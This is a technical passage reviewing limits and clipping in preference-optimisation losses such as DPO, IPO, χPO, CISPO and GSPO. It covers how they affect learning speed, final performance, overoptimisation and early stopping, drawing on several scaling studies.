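The table compares limits on the three quantities that can become extreme and on the fall in the chosen response's probability. A "target" removes the incentive to go past it on a training pair. A "bound" holds regardless of what happens in training. Numerical values assume β = 0.1 and, for χPO, rewards between 0 and 1.

| Limit | Predicted preference | Chosen-to-rejected ratio | Next-token probabilities | Fall in the chosen response |
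|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger β | None | Smaller margin for a given preference | None | None |
| Soft cap on token logits | No useful bound | Bound, but very loose | Bound on the odds, loose at a cap of 30 | No useful bound |
| IPO | Target of 0.62 | Target of 5 nats | None | No direct limit, small fall in one test |
| χPO with its clip | Target of 0.88 | Target below 20 nats | None | None |
| PPO's ratio clip | Slows change | Slows change | Slows change if ratios reach the limit | Slows change |
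| Gradient-norm clipping | Limits unusual batches | Limits unusual batches | Limits unusual batches | Limits unusual batches |
| Bounded-DPO | None | None | None | Stops at about half, if the pair's loss never rises |
| DPO-Shift and Gate-DPO | None | Slows growth | No direct limit | Discourages it |
| Total-likelihood regulariser | None | None | Corrects outlier tokens in the training pairs | Discourages it |
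| Logits-SAM | None | None | None | Slows it |

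## Do the limits cost speed or final performance?

None of these limits fully prevents extreme probabilities, so their effect on learning speed and final performance also matters. Critics of tight limits usually point to a lower score at the end of a run, which can have several causes. The limit may slow learning without changing the score the model eventually reaches. It may lower the asymptote, the score the model would approach with unlimited compute. Or the run without the limit may be near an early peak and about to get worse, while the run with the limit keeps improving.

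The invented scores below illustrate the difference. Each cell gives the limited run first and the unlimited run second.

| Effect of the limit | After 1,000 steps | After 3,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows learning | 40, 50 | 54, 58 | 60, 60 |
| Lowers the asymptote | 40, 50 | 47, 58 | 50, 60 |
| Prevents a later decline | 40, 50 | 50, 48 | 54, 38 |

After 1,000 steps, the limited run is 10 points behind in every row. A developer who evaluates only at that step can't tell whether to train for longer, loosen the limit or leave it alone.

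### Fitting the whole curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separated speed from final performance by fitting a curve to each training run:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate on held-out problems after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is now the asymptote, not PPO's advantage. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A limit that only slows learning raises C_mid or lowers B, while one that reduces final performance lowers A.

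The project used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Every 100 training steps, the model answered 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each. Three repeats of the same recipe gave asymptotes that varied by at most ±0.015, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve fitted to its first half predicted an asymptote of 0.645, and the second half followed that curve closely. A power law fitted to the same half predicted an asymptote of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. The estimated asymptote therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

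The fits also include a real case of slower learning with a better result. Increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 raised C_mid from 2,542 to 10,909 GPU-hours and A from 0.610 to 0.645. If both runs started from a pass rate of 0.3, the fitted curves would cross at about 40,000 GPU-hours, and any comparison before then would favour the smaller batch.

However, the formula can only describe a curve that keeps rising. Some recipes that Khatri and colleagues compared eventually broke down, including a GRPO run that became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. A fit to the early part of such a run gives an asymptote that the run never reaches.

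### What the clip thresholds changed

Khatri and colleagues varied the clip threshold in three losses. With DAPO, raising the upper limit on the probability ratio increased the asymptote up to a point, then lowered it. They found this striking because many training settings affect only the speed of learning. On this evidence, a clip that is too tight or too loose can lower final performance.

CISPO, which caps a token's weight but keeps its gradient, was much less sensitive to the value of its cap. Caps of 4, 5 and 8 on the ratio gave no significant difference in performance. But these caps are very loose compared with DAPO's, which was 1.26 in the recipe the team compared with others. The copy of the model that generated the responses was at most eight updates behind the one in training, so few tokens probably reached a ratio of 4. If so, the three settings were nearly equivalent, and the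 sweep gives little evidence of how much a tight cap would hurt performance.

GSPO clips whole responses using an average ratio per token, so its thresholds are much smaller. The original scale of about 10⁻⁴ worked poorly here. Thresholds of 4 × 10⁻³ and 5 × 10⁻³ gave similar results, with a slightly better fit at 5 × 10⁻³. Despite this similarity, several GSPO runs diverged partway through training. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed the problem for the 8-billion-parameter models but not for Scout, a larger Llama 4 model.

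Khatri and colleagues reached a much higher asymptote when they replaced DAPO's loss with CISPO or GSPO and kept the rest of their baseline. Discarded gradients alone don't seem to explain the difference, because GSPO also discards the gradients of clipped responses and did almost as well as CISPO.

Numerical precision may be a better explanation. The baseline used DAPO's clip and had an asymptote of 0.52. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision raised the asymptote to 0.61, as high as the full recipe with CISPO. Higher precision reduces the numerical differences between the generating and training software, and those differences can affect which tokens a clip at 1.26 removes. The threshold's effect on the asymptote may partly reflect them.

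The final recipe, ScaleRL, combined the higher precision with other improvements. Switching its loss back to DAPO's changed the asymptote by less than the margin of error but slowed learning. When the team refitted the curves with a common asymptote, B was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO. At those values, going from half of the total gain to 90% requires 3.0 times as much compute with CISPO and 3.5 times with DAPO. In a well-tuned recipe, then, the tighter clip seems to have slowed learning somewhat and reduced final performance little or not at all.

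The results of the threshold sweeps are less certain than those of the long runs. Khatri and colleagues typically ran these early experiments for 3,500 to 5,000 GPU-hours and excluded the first 1,500 from the fits, which left roughly 15 to 25 evaluations for estimating three parameters. The 0.02 margin comes from longer, more stable runs.

All of this evidence comes from reasoning tasks with checkable rewards, so we can only infer how it applies to preference data. Preference training has a greater risk of overoptimisation, where further training makes the responses worse.

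### When quality peaks before training ends

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues documented this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC replaces DPO's loss with a hinge loss that is flat beyond a fixed preference logit. They tried seven values of β for each loss and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

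Win rates rose with the KL divergence from the reference model, then fell. Among the 6.9-billion-parameter models, those with the loosest KL constraints peaked after only a quarter of an epoch. The smallest models began to decline almost immediately. At a given β, IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model and was less prone to decline, with little or no decline in the largest model. SLiC's loss, like IPO's, stops pushing a pair at a finite margin, but SLiC behaved much like DPO, so a finite target does not reliably prevent the decline.

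Rafailov and colleagues described the win rates with a formula from earlier work on separate reward models. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and two fitted constants, a and b, it is

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). Rescaling the formula so that its peak value is 1 shows how much performance is lost when a limit stops the model short of the peak or lets it go past.

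| KL divergence relative to the best value | Share of the best result |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% |
| One half | 95% |
| Equal | 100% |
| Double | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |

The curve is flat near the top, so a limit that is slightly too tight reduces final performance only a little. Overshooting the peak by a factor of four reduces performance more than twice as much as undershooting it by the same factor. A quadratic in d fitted the data about as well and would fall even faster beyond the peak. Under either formula, a limit that slows a model's movement away from its reference can still improve its final performance.

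More recent experiments showed the same pattern with longer training. Barla and colleagues used DPO to train several models on UltraFeedback for several epochs. Each model's win rate against its starting version rose during the first few epochs and then dropped significantly.

The best divergence should also depend on the amount of data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much divergence can help. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With n comparisons, the average gain in true reward over the reference model is at most

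s · √(2 · min(KL, log(1 + 2pn)))

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the minimum limits how selective the model can be at a given divergence. The second limits how well n comparisons can identify good responses, since they involve at most 2n of them. Once the KL divergence exceeds the second term, moving further cannot raise the bound.

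With 300,000 comparisons, the useful divergence is at most about 13 nats per response, and about 6 nats if p is one in a thousand. Collecting ten times as much data would add at most 2.3 nats. Models can easily diverge further than that. Kruzhilov measured 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01, which would be 108 nats for a 200-token response.

A developer still might not be able to remove 90% of the divergence without losing quality. Ordinary training may use much of its divergence on changes that don't affect quality, such as a shift in style, so it may need more than the theory suggests. Aouad and colleagues tested their law by selecting or reweighting responses according to a learned reward, which uses divergence efficiently. The law fitted their measurements well, with R² between 97% and 99%, but they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. Their bound also flattens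 where real performance can fall, so it can show when further divergence stops helping but can't show when it starts to do harm.

### Early stopping as an alternative

If quality peaks early in training, a developer can stop there without changing the loss. Much of the limits' apparent benefit could therefore come from comparing a limited method with DPO at the same step, after DPO has passed its peak. Stopping DPO earlier would also have avoided the decline in quality. Huang and colleagues' results on summarisation fit this explanation, because χPO outperformed DPO only with more epochs or a smaller β.

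The usual signals for early stopping are unreliable. In Barla and colleagues' experiments, the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss did not have the best win rate, and checkpoints with a higher loss often wrote better responses. One possible reason is that a few confident mistakes dominate the average loss, since a pair with a preference logit of −5 contributes about as much as seven pairs with a logit of 0. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit rewards predicted the win rate.

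Another possible guide to good checkpoints is the implicit reward of the chosen response. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports 16 DPO configurations with different values of β, learning rates and numbers of steps. One of them overfitted so badly that its score on banking tasks fell to 0.01. The sign of the chosen response's reward was a better guide to good checkpoints than the margin or accuracy. Requiring a positive reward may suit tasks where the chosen response is a correct action, but it would have rejected Yan and colleagues' best mathematics models, because their chosen responses became less likely.

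The most direct signal is the quality of newly generated responses. Timings from Barla and colleagues suggest that developers can monitor it during training, although the paper says this is impossible. Generating and judging responses to 805 prompts took about half an hour for an 8-billion-parameter model, while an epoch of DPO took 3.6 hours. Four evaluations per epoch would add about two hours, and using fewer prompts would reduce that. The developer would need separate prompts for the final comparison.

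In one test, Barla and colleagues partly controlled for early stopping by comparing each method at its best epoch. With a Llama model, χPO won 70.7% of comparisons against the starting model, and DPO with an added supervised fine-tuning term won 69.7%. With a Mistral model, the figures were 82.8% and 72.4%. Stopping at the wrong epoch can't explain a gap as large as the one on Mistral. But each method had only one learning rate, one β and one random seed, and the baseline was not plain DPO. They also set R_max to 10, so χPO's clip would apply only beyond a preference logit of 20, and the result therefore supports χPO's stronger penalty on divergence rather than its clip.

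In theory, finite targets have one advantage over early stopping: they limit training on each pair separately, whereas early stopping ends training on every pair at once, including difficult pairs that the model has not yet learned. DPO already reduces the weight of pairs that the model ranks correctly, so the advantage may be small. If it matters, well-tuned IPO should outperform well-tuned DPO.

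### Tuned comparisons of preference losses

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses after tuning each of them. Four (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are pairwise, meaning they depend on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) are pointwise, meaning they push each response's score up or down separately. In the main experiments, the team tried at least 24 combinations for each loss, using at least six values of β and four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶.

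The table gives win rates in per cent. For the first column, GPT-4o judged 500 summaries for each model. The second column uses ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

| Loss | Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | ArenaHard, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 15.2 |
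| ASFT | 87.2 | 13.5 |

On summarisation, seven of the eight losses scored within 2.4 points of each other, each with a sampling error of about 1.3 points. The differences were also small for the 3-billion-parameter model trained on more varied tasks. But with the 8-billion-parameter model and Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one.

IPO and DPO had almost identical results in both columns, but in the ξ-DPO experiments IPO trailed DPO on three of four models, by as much as 11 points. The models and data also differ, so tuning may not explain the whole change. Still, the tuned results provide no evidence that IPO's finite target lowers or raises final performance.

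Finite targets don't explain the remaining gap either. Among the pointwise losses, Cal-DPO and NCA have a finite target for the chosen response's implicit reward, while APO-Zero and ASFT do not. Cal-DPO and NCA scored 15.2 and 15.1 on ArenaHard, between the scores of the other two. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity by shifting the scores of all responses to a prompt together, which doesn't change their ranking.

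Comparing methods without tuning β can be misleading. ORPO and ASFT originally had no β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. Adding and tuning it raised the win rate on summaries by 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 points for ASFT. Subtracting those gains from the win rates in the table gives about 83% for ORPO and 44% for ASFT, so the change reduced the gap between them from roughly 39 points to 3.

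A claim that one loss beats another at a single β or learning rate may therefore reflect only the values tested. Using the same values for IPO and DPO does not make the comparison fair, because their margins and gradients differ so much. At β = 0.1, DPO needs a margin of 46 nats to reach a predicted preference of 0.99. IPO would need a β of about 0.011 to target the same margin.

Comparing only the best tuned results can also hide a practical benefit. A limit that widens the range of settings that work, as χPO's did on summarisation, helps a developer who can do only two or three training runs, even when the best results are equal. Gorbatovski and colleagues' main comparison measures the best final quality of each loss, not how quickly each one learns, and it doesn't cover ratio clips or caps on token logits.

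### What a decisive comparison would hold equal

A fair test of a limit would compare models at the same KL divergence from the reference model. Matching β is not enough, since Kruzhilov's sweep showed that lowering β can move a model further away or keep it closer. Researchers would need several checkpoints from each run to plot quality against divergence. Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted these curves for their eight losses. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the pairwise losses reached higher quality than the pointwise ones, although the confidence intervals overlapped. The methods should also use the same preference data, because in Aouad and colleagues' model, how much divergence is useful depends on the number of comparisons.

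Each method needs its own search over learning rates, with the same number of trials. If the best rate is at the edge of the range, the search should extend past that edge. The comparison should also include plain DPO with early stopping, with the stopping point chosen the same way as for the limited methods.

The methods being compared must also use the same amount of compute, counting every gradient step and any responses generated during training. P²O, for example, took three gradient steps on each batch, while DPO took one. Runs should continue until quality levels off or falls, and should be repeated with enough random seeds to show how much peak quality varies by chance.

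The final evaluation should use fresh responses to new prompts, judged by people or by a model that wasn't used to choose the checkpoints. Margins and implicit-reward accuracy are poor substitutes, partly because some methods reduce them on purpose. DPO-Shift, for instance, allows a smaller margin between the chosen and rejected responses to keep the chosen response's probability from falling.

Comparing the resulting curves would then distinguish two kinds of limit. If the limited and unlimited runs follow the same curve of quality against divergence, the limit only changes how fast the model moves along that curve, and early stopping could replace the limit. If the limited run reaches higher quality at the same divergence, the limit has changed which responses gain probability, and stopping the unlimited run sooner would not give the same result.
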